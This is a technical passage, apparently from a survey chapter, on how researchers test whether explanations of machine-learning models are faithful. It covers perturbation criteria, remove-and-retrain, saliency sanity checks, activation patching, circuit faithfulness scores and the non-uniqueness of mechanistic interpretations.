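Shanklin and colleagues put such tests into a common form. To define one, a researcher has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results into one number. For an explanation $e$,

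$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega)\right]$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution of comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ assesses the model's response to each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments, usually by averaging. The choice of $\ell$ depends on what someone takes the explanation to claim about the model. The researchers rewrote eight existing criteria in this form, keeping the order in which each one ranks explanations.

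| Criterion | An explanation does well if |
|---|---|
| Infidelity | its scores predict the change in output for each alteration |
| Faithfulness correlation | the total score of a random set of inputs tracks the drop in output from replacing that set |
| Comprehensiveness | removing the rationale lowers the output |
| Area over the perturbation curve | removing inputs in order of importance lowers the output quickly |
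| Prediction gap on important features | disturbing the top-ranked inputs changes the output a lot |
| Sufficiency | the rationale alone keeps the output high |
| Insertion | restoring inputs in order of importance raises the output quickly |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | disturbing all the other inputs changes the output little |

The top two criteria test an attribution's numbers, the next three test whether the output depends on the chosen inputs, and the last three test whether those inputs are enough. Criteria within a group also differ in smaller ways. For instance, if removing the rationale makes the model more confident, the explanation scores worse on comprehensiveness but better on the prediction gap on important features, which measures the size of the change regardless of direction.

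To show that these choices matter, Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four inputs that outputs a score of 20 when all four are present. They compare three attributions, using the two inputs with the highest attribution scores as the rationale. They measure infidelity by removing one input at a time.

| Scores for inputs 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
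|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is the best of the three on one criterion, and any two criteria rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders. This happens because the inputs interact. Removing input 1 lowers the model's score by 12 points, more than any other single removal, so an attribution must give input 1 a high value to predict that drop. But inputs 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1, while inputs 2 and 3 alone produce 7. Adding an input never lowers the model's score, so the model is not otherwise unusual. The example proves that reversals can happen, but it doesn't show how often they happen in practice.

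Shanklin and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for the one criterion that measures faithfulness correctly, because faithfulness is incompletely specified. It requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but nobody can check accuracy without a definite claim, and a rationale or a list of scores does not come with one. The criteria therefore disagree because each measures a different quantity exactly, not because they are noisy measurements of the same quantity. Researchers have to justify their choice of criterion by the use they have in mind, as the paper tries to do for the notices that US lenders must send to refused applicants.

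This fits Ana's letter well. Once the bank says which reading of "because of debt" it means, one run of the model is enough to check whether the letter is true. But the argument has a limited scope. The framework admits only tests that compare the model's outputs on different inputs, so we should expect all eight criteria to share a standard of accuracy. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge a possible rival view, that an explanation is faithful only if it is part of the model's internal computation. They limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models.

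### Inputs the model has never met

All eight criteria require running the model on altered inputs. This is harmless for the lending model, whose rule gives a sensible answer for any applicant, but a neural network learns how to behave only on inputs like those in its training data. If a researcher blanks out part of a photograph and the network changes its answer, the missing part may have mattered, or the network may have reacted to the blank patch because it was unlike anything in the training data.

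Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They started with a network that classified 76.68% of photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average color, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and accuracy recovered to 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and accuracy had fallen to 0.5% largely because the altered images were unfamiliar to the original network.

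They address this by retraining after every removal, a procedure they call ROAR ("remove and retrain"). An explanation method ranks the pixels of every image in the training and test sets. The researchers then replace the top-ranked share of pixels with the average color, train five networks from scratch and measure their accuracy. A better ranking should cause a larger drop in accuracy.

They first tried this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which contained information about the answer. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Without retraining the model, accuracy dropped early, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it did not drop until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

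On three collections of photographs, plain gradients and two related heatmap methods, all popular, did worse than a random ranking of the pixels. They also did no better than an edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all. Two other methods, which make heatmaps for 15 noisy copies of the image and combine them by their squares or their variance, did far better than random.

One problem with ROAR is that it tests a retrained network rather than the one being explained. If Ana's bank deleted all debt ratios and retrained, the new model could learn to use overdrafts instead, since they tend to go with high debts. Its accuracy might hardly fall, even though the original model relied on debt. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs can hide one another's importance. They suggest removing inputs in stages and watching for a sudden drop in accuracy once the last copy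 of the information is gone. This would show that the inputs were redundant, but not which of them the original model used.

The retrained network may also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If a heatmap marks a bird precisely, removing the marked pixels leaves a hole shaped like a bird. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that the procedure also has a persistent bias related to how blurry an attribution is. ROAR is therefore better evidence about how much information certain pixels contain than about how a particular network uses them.

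### Training the model on inputs with gaps

A developer can avoid this problem by training the model on incomplete inputs from the start, so that the model under explanation is also the one under test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* takes this route and builds it into a definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful with respect to a family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$ if it meets two conditions:

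- Agreement: for every intervention in the family, the change in output that the attribution predicts, $\hat{\Delta}$, is close to the actual change $\Delta$, so that $|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for these interventions, so that the altered inputs are not strange to it.

Ana's case shows why the definition has to name a family. If the family contains only the removal of one problem at a time, scores of 0 and 0 predict every change exactly, so agreement holds with $\xi = 0$. If the family also includes removing both problems together, the same scores are off by 0.8 for that removal. The best scores are then about 0.27 each, which miss every change by about 0.27. No other pair can do better, because the three errors always add up to at least 0.8. This error comes from the linearity assumption, since adding a separate score for each problem cannot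 represent an effect that either problem alone is enough to produce.

The paper uses the conditions to identify weaknesses in older methods. Gradients measure the response to tiny changes, while people usually want to know about large ones, so gradients can fail the agreement condition. For example, for an applicant with a debt ratio of 50% and no late payments, a tiny change in the ratio does not affect the refusal probability, so the gradient is 0. Yet reducing the ratio to 39% lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1. Methods that replace words with zeros or random words can fail the validity condition, because ordinary training does not include such inputs.

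The paper's own language model, Steerling-8B, meets the validity condition because it is trained on masked text, so a masked word is not an unusual input. During training, a mask symbol hides a random share of the text, from none to all of it, and the model has to restore the original. To measure how much a word matters, the developers mask it and record how far the score of the model's output falls. Training also includes other constraints meant to make the model readable. With all of them in place, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

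This helps developers who are willing to build a model for the purpose, but not an auditor who has to examine an existing one. It also doesn't deal with redundancy. A model trained on inputs with gaps may infer a masked word from the rest of the sentence, and the output will then change little even if the model normally uses that word. The same problem arises in Ana's case, where the output stays at 0.9 when only the debt is removed.

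### Scrambling the model

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an explanation of what a network has learned should change when researchers destroy that learning. They replaced a trained network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with random ones, starting at the output end and working back layer by layer. At each stage they compared the new heatmap with the original.

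Plain gradients changed, as they should, and so did the heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that works from the network's last image-processing layer. But the heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient method that gives cleaner pictures, stayed the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Someone who saw such a heatmap outline a bird might conclude that the network had recognized the bird, but a random network would have produced the same picture.

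Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, still showed the bird after much of the network had been randomized. But the signs of the scores were not preserved, so pixels that had counted for the prediction could now count against it. Someone who looked only at the strength of the colors could have missed this change.

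The researchers also trained a network on images with randomly shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of the labels, and compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network. An explanation that stays the same cannot depend on the relation between images and labels. For instance, if training a network on medical scans with shuffled diagnoses made no difference to a heatmap, the heatmap could not show what links a scan to its diagnosis.

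*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results depend on the images. Its experiments use pictures that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one model trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. An accurate heatmap should highlight only the object that determines the model's answer. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on these tasks, and the paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer either method. A method that fails on one set of images may therefore still be useful on others, though its heatmaps for the images it failed on were not evidence about the network.

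Passing the test shows less than failing it. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would pass, because its explanations would change completely every time the weights were scrambled, even though none of them would be true.

Adebayo and colleagues argue that every explanation method, even one that passes, ignores some differences between models, and that a user should reject a method that ignores differences relevant to the task. Ana's Shapley scores would probably change if the bank scrambled the model, but they are the same under the "or" model and the "and" model, so she cannot use them to work out what to fix.

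### Accepting only claims that a run can settle

The tests described so far score a whole explanation or a whole method. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, propose checking each statement in an explanation separately before the user sees it. They work with systems in which a language model chooses explanation tools, runs them and writes up the results. Such a system can present an unreliable attribution in fluent, convincing prose.

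FAX treats the draft explanation as a set of hypotheses. The language model splits it into individual claims and looks for a test that could prove each doubtful claim wrong. It then edits the input and runs the model being explained, or searches for an edit that changes that model's decision. FAX may use Shapley scores and similar tools to come up with a claim, but not to confirm one. The final text keeps the claims that pass, drops or rewrites those that fail, and omits the undecided ones or marks them as uncertain.

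The researchers tried this on three models that play a survival game. One had learned to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. If a draft states that a model made a stone pickaxe to get iron, FAX can remove the iron from the scene and check whether the model still makes the pickaxe.

Each finished explanation was scored by having a language model use it to make five predictions about what the player would do in edited scenes, then running the player to check them. The model, Qwen3-32B, also wrote the explanations in FAX. With FAX, 46% of the predictions were right, compared with 20% for the best existing approach and 17% for FAX without the checking step. Asking the model to reflect on its draft without running any tests gave 18%, so the improvement did not come from rewriting alone.

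The comparison did not give the systems without checks the same number of extra model runs, so some of the gain may come from having more information rather than from testing particular claims. FAX also checks its drafts by editing scenes, the same method Kim and colleagues then use to score them. And because the predictions come from the explanation itself, the test is easier for an explanation that makes a few simple claims. Kim and colleagues therefore also report a language model's rating of how informative the explanations were. The score was 0.90 both with and without the checking step.

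A second experiment shows how a prediction test can mislead. The researchers tested whether explanations implied the right direction of change in the output of models that predict diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. Guessing would score about 0.5. A language model with no explanation tools scored 0.74, slightly above the 0.70 for FAX, apparently because the models behave much as general knowledge would suggest. The researchers then removed the number of prior crimes from the reoffending data and retrained that model. The language model without tools had scored 0.78 on the original reoffending model, but scored 0.54 on the retrained one. The earlier score was higher because its explanations matched common sense about reoffending, and the original model happened to match it too.

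Under this rule, Ana's bank would send only statements it can check by running the model. "If your debts were low and nothing else changed, the model would still refuse you" can be checked with one run. "Refused because of debt" would not qualify until the bank specified what it meant. "High debt or a late payment is always enough for refusal" is harder to check, because a single exception would refute it, and however many applicants the bank tests, there could be an exception among the rest. The rule makes explanations narrower, and Kim and colleagues accept that their tests answer local questions and may convey less than a broad summary would. The rule also excludes any statement about whether the model processed Ana's debts or her late payment first, since both versions of the model give the same output for every application the bank could try.

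## Faithfulness to mechanism: tests that intervene inside the model

Selection sort and insertion sort are programs that put a list of numbers in order. Selection sort finds the smallest number and swaps it into first place, then finds the smallest of the rest and swaps it into second place, and so on. Insertion sort goes through the list from left to right and moves each number back to its proper place among the numbers before it. Both return the same output for any given list. If someone believes that insertion sort works by repeatedly picking out the smallest remaining number, they can't discover the mistake by checking its outputs, whatever lists they try.

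The two programs differ in their intermediate steps. The table shows the steps each one takes to sort 2, 3, 1. The last row gives the result if someone pauses each program after its first step and changes the first number to 9.

| | Selection sort | Insertion sort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 3, 1 |
| After the first step | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 1 |
| After the second step | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
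| After the second step, with the 9 | 9, 2, 3 | 1, 9, 3 |

Selection sort never revisits the first position, so the 9 stays there. Insertion sort compares the 1 with both numbers before it and moves it to the front. Intervening halfway through therefore distinguishes two programs that give the same output for every input. It could also distinguish the two versions of the lending model, one that checks debts first and one that checks late payments first.

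*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily, or mechanistically, faithful if its steps also match the model's steps. Suppose an explanation $E$ implies a state $s_i$ at layer $i$ of a network, where the actual activation is $x_i$. Then $E$ is mechanistically faithful over a set of inputs $D$ to the extent that $s_i$ closely matches $x_i$ at every layer for those inputs.

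A model's internal steps matter even to someone who cares only about outputs, because nobody can test a neural network on every input. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, point out that two models can behave identically in tests although one computes its answers soundly and the other relies on a brittle shortcut. Their example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish using the masculine form. If one neuron controls this choice, and in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron might stand for "doctor" or for "man". Only in the first case does the model infer sex from profession. A sentence about a man with another job would distinguish the two cases, because the neuron should activate only if it stands for "man".

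An explanation in words does not specify activation values, so before researchers can test the claim that a model "thinks of Texas first", they have to decide which activations would count as thinking of Texas. Much of the disagreement about these tests is about that decision.

### Overwriting activations

Researchers look for a network's steps by overwriting some of its activations in the middle of a run. Ablation overwrites an activation in order to delete the information it carries. Activation patching overwrites it with the activation from a different input. A well-studied example uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which the language model GPT-2 completes with "Mary". A patching experiment on one component goes as follows:

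1. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, which has the same structure but three unrelated names, and save the component's activation.
2. Run the model on the original prompt up to that component.
3. Replace the component's activation with the saved one and let the rest of the network finish.
4. Compare the output with the normal output. If the model no longer prefers "Mary" to "John", the component was carrying information that the answer depended on.

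The researcher can also run the experiment in reverse, by inserting an activation from the original prompt into a run on the corrupted one and checking whether the preference for "Mary" returns.

Copying in the two directions can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a neuron matters. Suppose the lending model is a small network with one neuron for high debt and one for late payments, each of which is 1 if the applicant has the problem and 0 otherwise. Ana has both problems and Ben has neither. If the bank copies Ben's debt neuron into Ana's run, her refusal probability stays at 0.9, because her late payment alone is enough to keep it there. If it copies Ana's debt neuron into Ben's run, his refusal probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree in the same way when a test changes inputs instead of neurons.

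Trained networks have this problem too. When a researcher removes one component, another may take over its function, making the removed component seem less important than it was. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many institutions, lists this "backup" behavior among the difficulties that circuit-finding methods have not overcome.

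### The Dallas experiment

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training data, and either route gives the same output.

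Most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers could not look for a Texas neuron. They instead trained a replacement model, which imitates part of the original using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognizable concept. The researchers then drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another on this prompt. According to the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". Some shortcut reasoning ran alongside these two steps.

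The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. They sorted the features into groups before measuring any effects, then suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other states' capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened the features for saying a capital and left "Texas" almost unchanged. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

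They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". This result is hard to explain if the model had only memorized a sentence about Dallas, since Dallas was still in the prompt. Other swaps also worked, although features for places that are not US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

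These features belong to the substitute, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that the explanation is therefore true of the original only if the substitute is faithful. Matching outputs cannot establish that, just as they cannot tell two sorting programs apart. But the paper also points out that Claude itself, not the substitute, answered "Sacramento". If the substitute had misrepresented Claude's computation, it would probably have predicted effects that then failed to appear. The paper concludes that the problem is smaller than it seemed but still there, because the features the researchers manipulated came from the substitute.

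*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, measured the gap between a small 18-layer language model and the replacement built for it. On prompts where the original was right but not very confident, the replacement gave the same next token (a word or part of a word) half the time. To draw a graph for a particular prompt, the researchers add a correction that makes the replacement match the original exactly on that prompt. Because the correction guarantees this match, the match is not evidence that the two models work alike.

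They therefore disturbed both models in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the differences grew from layer to layer. They also used the graph to estimate how strongly one feature influenced another, and compared this with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72. These results suggest that the graphs are a good guide to which parts influence which nearby parts, but not to the details of long chains.

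The substitute can also reach the model's result by different steps. In a version with separate features for each layer, given a prompt that pairs capitals with countries, "Copenhagen" features activated "Denmark" features, and the two then reinforced each other over several layers. The version that Lindsey and colleagues used merges such repeated steps into one. If Claude follows the longer process, the merged graph predicts its answer correctly but misdescribes how Claude reaches it, like the mistaken account of insertion sort.

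Some checks in the Dallas experiment could not have failed. The method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence. Ameisen and colleagues report that they usually tried the intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. This is reasonable for finding out whether an effect exists, but it provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary use.

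The experiment is good evidence that Claude represented Texas as an intermediate step in reaching "Austin" in this case, but it doesn't establish how often language models answer such questions in two steps. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from these successes. A feature's role can also depend on the kind of text. Lee and colleagues describe a feature that researchers identified in chat conversations, where it controlled refusals, but this role did not carry over to text from the web.

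### Scoring a circuit

To test whether a circuit carries out a behavior, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how well the behavior survives. A common score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

where $m$ is performance on the task, "full" is the intact model, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. For the prompt about John and Mary, $m$ could be how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John". Suppose the difference is 4 for the intact model, 3.25 for the circuit and 1 for the empty one. The circuit then scores $(3.25 - 1)/(4 - 1) = 75\%$. Without the correction for the empty model, it would get $3.25/4 = 81\%$. The correction matters because the empty model may favor the right name for reasons unrelated to the prompt, for example because "Mary" is more common, and the circuit should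 get no credit for that.

The score measures sufficiency, so the whole network always gets 100%. Sharkey and colleagues explain that researchers therefore also check whether a circuit includes unnecessary parts and whether it omits important ones. Some components push the model away from the right answer, so a circuit that omits them can outperform the intact model and score above 100%. If the circuit in the example had reached 4.75, it would have scored 125% but described the model less accurately than a circuit that reached 4.

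The result depends heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices:

- how finely to divide the network, for instance into layers or single neurons;
- whether to ablate a component, one connection between components, or a whole path from input to output;
- what to put in place of the activation;
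- whether to do this at every word of the prompt or only at certain positions;
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made all the same choices.

The choice of replacement value matters when a test ablates a component. Setting a neuron's activation to zero is simple, but its normal activation may never be close to zero, so the network can end up in a state it never reaches in ordinary use. Adding random noise carries the same risk, as does blanking out part of a photograph. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over many similar prompts, and resample ablation uses its activation on another prompt. Both keep the network closer to normal, but they remove only the information that varies between the prompts, so anything common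 to all of them remains, such as the fact that the next word should be a name.

Miller and colleagues tried these variations on the best-known circuit in a language model, which Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 for the task of choosing between "John" and "Mary". Wang's team used mean ablation on whole components at the positions the circuit specifies, and reported a score of 87% without correcting for the empty model. The score rose substantially when Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of components, and fell when they ablated at every position. Resample ablation tended to give lower scores than mean ablation. The circuit is a set of connections at particular positions, so ablating connections at those positions is the closest test of what Wang's team proposed, and the median score on that test was well over 100%.

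The result also depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the intact model favors the right name by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, and the circuit favors it by 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the score is 100%. But the separate prompts score 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang's team averaged first. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they calculated a percentage for each prompt, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches GPT-2 on average but not on many individual prompts.

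Miller and colleagues argue that these results show more than that some methods are better than others. Their example is a tiny network in which the right answer is known, built with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program directly into network weights without any training. The network computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections supplies the position of each character, which the program needs. Positions are the same for every text, so resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy and the output doesn't change. Zero ablation removes the information, and the network fails. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

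Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this network. All three seemed to miss part of the circuit, but the methods used or approximated resample ablation, while the researchers compared the results with the connections that matter under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to work on single connections and compared the results with the connections that matter under resample ablation. All three then found the circuit perfectly.

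So a circuit needs a stated background before anyone can call it right or wrong. To explain how GPT-2 decides that a name should come next, a researcher would use zero ablation. To explain how it then chooses between the names, mean ablation is the better choice. Shanklin and colleagues take a similar position on tests that change the input, where each criterion checks a different claim. Stating the background does not make a circuit faithful if its score varies wildly from prompt to prompt under a single method, and Sharkey and colleagues still list the low faithfulness of known circuits as an open problem in the field.

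### Patches that take another route

Patching can change a model's output in the expected way without using the part of the network that normally does the work. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed this for subspace patching, which replaces only part of an activation, such as its value along one direction. Researchers use subspace patching because networks often spread a concept over many neurons.

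A made-up network with three neurons shows how this can happen. Neurons A and B are both 1 if an applicant has high debt. A drives the output, but nothing later in the network uses B. Neuron C can affect the output, but it is 0 for every real applicant. The output is $A + 2C$, where 1 means refusal.

| | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with high debt | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Applicant with low debt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
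| Applicant with high debt, after the patch | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The researcher patches the direction in which B and C rise together, changing both by equal amounts until their sum matches that of the applicant with low debt. The sum has to fall from 1 to 0, so each neuron falls by 0.5. The output drops to 0, just as it would if the debt were low, and the reverse patch would raise it from 0 to 1. A still registers high debt, but a researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the network stores debt in B and C. The patch worked by activating neuron C, which plays no part in any real decision. Makelov and colleagues call such a route a dormant parallel pathway.

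They conclude only that researchers need further evidence before calling a subspace faithful, not that they should give up subspace patching. In the made-up network, patching each neuron separately would be enough. Patching B does nothing because no other part of the network uses it, patching C does nothing because it is 0 for both applicants, and patching A changes the output from 1 to 0.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend distributed alignment search, a method that finds such directions by training. They object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also argue that the illusions in Makelov and colleagues' experiments resulted from how the method was trained and evaluated. Still, they credit the examples with moving the field forward.

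They also defend the method by arguing that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, think this settles the dispute because it makes clear what the explanations are for. It seems to settle the dispute only for people who want to change an output, for example by editing a stored fact, since they may not mind which route the change takes. Anyone who wants to know how the model reaches its decisions has still learned something false from the patch on B and C, however well the patch controls the output.

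### Many mechanisms for one behavior

Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual tests could single out one mechanism even in a network small enough to search completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the second is 1 and the first is 0.

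They listed every circuit in the network, ran each one on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logical operations, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

One neuron can have several consistent readings. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If a researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes "or". If the threshold is 1.5, it computes "and". Both readings describe the neuron correctly, and either will pass the test if the rest of the interpretation fits.

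The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. The usual test is interchange intervention accuracy. A researcher picks one of the algorithm's intermediate results and the neurons that supposedly hold it. The researcher then runs the algorithm on one input, replaces the intermediate result with the one from another input, and makes the corresponding swap in the network. The accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree. Replacing Texas with California was a swap of this kind, with the state as the intermediate result. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to neurons with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

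The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. None of the trained networks had only one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

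A circuit passes if it can do the job on its own, so 85 perfect circuits may mean that the network contains a lot of redundancy. Two explanations that name different sufficient causes can both be true, as with Ana's debts and her late payment. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, and some of those could be true together. But redundancy cannot explain why a single circuit has hundreds of interpretations. This is a more serious problem, because the interpretations give different accounts of what the same neurons do.

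Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has one ideal explanation, which researchers try to approximate. The XOR results show that the standard tests would not identify that explanation even if a researcher had already found it, but the results do not refute the claim that it exists.

One response Méloux and colleagues consider is to stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that helps people predict or control the model, which amounts to replacing faithfulness validation with operational validation. Another is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one, and it would be strange to reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. They find it more promising to combine several kinds of evidence, and to use stricter tests that require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal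 states and justify whatever it leaves out. They also acknowledge that uniqueness may be unattainable, as in physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

Large language models may not behave like tiny networks trained on logic puzzles. Méloux and colleagues accept this but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. Lee and colleagues report a similar difficulty in language models, where several distinct features can appear to influence the same behavior and the method doesn't identify which is the real cause.

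### When the translation does the work

Looking for an algorithm in a network requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's intermediate results. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm perfectly.

The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations, and that the rest of the network can still produce every possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from the activation and look up the algorithm's intermediate result. After a swap, it can supply an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The map contains all the steps of the algorithm, so the network might not contain any of them. Someone could use this method to conclude, wrongly,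 that insertion sort implements selection sort.

The researchers confirmed this in experiments on untrained language models with random weights, which could not choose between "John" and "Mary". When they searched these models for an algorithm that makes this choice, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% with flexible maps. They got a similar result for the smallest models in the trained Pythia family, which cannot do the task either.

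Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the activations but cannot act as lookup tables. Sutter and colleagues agree that this works. However, it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they do not always do so. Researchers therefore risk missing a real mechanism if they allow only linear maps, and finding a spurious one if they allow more flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

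In their experiments, a perfect score required simpler and simpler maps as the language models were trained. As a control, a researcher who has matched an algorithm to a trained network can therefore repeat the search with the same kind of map on a copy with random weights. If the score is just as high, it reflects the map and not what the network has learned. This test can expose a bad explanation, but passing it doesn't prove that an explanation is good. The same is true of scrambling a network to see whether its heatmaps change.

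The result also shows that the layer-by-layer definition of mechanistic faithfulness is incomplete. Comparing an explanation's states with the network's activations at each layer means little without limits on how the states may be translated into activations. The Dallas experiment is less vulnerable to this problem than a search with a flexible map, because its features came from a general replacement model not trained to find an algorithm for naming capitals, and the researchers fixed the groups before measuring the effects.

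### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers have no known correct answer to check against when they test a trained network, so they also try their methods on networks whose mechanism they already know. Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to make such a network. Researchers can compile a program into weights, as Tracr does, or train an ordinary network while forcing its internal states to follow a chosen algorithm. They can then count how many of the right components a method finds and how many wrong ones it adds.

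Failure on such a network is good evidence against a method, provided that the answer key suits the method. The network that counts the letter x shows how an unsuitable key can make a good method look bad. Success is weaker evidence, because a compiled network does only what its program requires, while neurons in trained networks often serve several purposes at once. Sharkey and colleagues worry that work on toy networks will encourage methods that fail in more realistic settings. They also criticize research on circuits in language models for mostly using tasks chosen for their simplicity. Attempts to find circuits for arbitrary tasks have been less successful. Karvonen and colleagues saw a similar gap between planted quirks and natural behavior.

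Researchers can narrow the gap by testing explanations of trained networks more strictly. In one project that Sharkey and colleagues mention, researchers believed that certain neurons in an image classifier detected curves. They built replacements for those neurons by hand, following their explanation, and put them into the network. This test is demanding because the explanation has to specify everything the rest of the network needs from those neurons.

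Researchers can also choose a task small enough to check every case. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. Some features estimated the rough size of the answer while others computed its last digit, which is not how people learn to add at school. For example, one feature was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and it promoted answers ending in 5.

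The researchers also found mistakes in their explanations by checking the complete record. When they had looked only at samples of text that activated a feature, they had mistaken a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 for one that responds to any sum ending in 5. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the second fits 37 + 58. They could check every such case for addition, but they expect these errors to be much more common for features involved in tasks such as refusing a request, where nobody can list all the cases.

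## Why an explanation that works may be unfaithful

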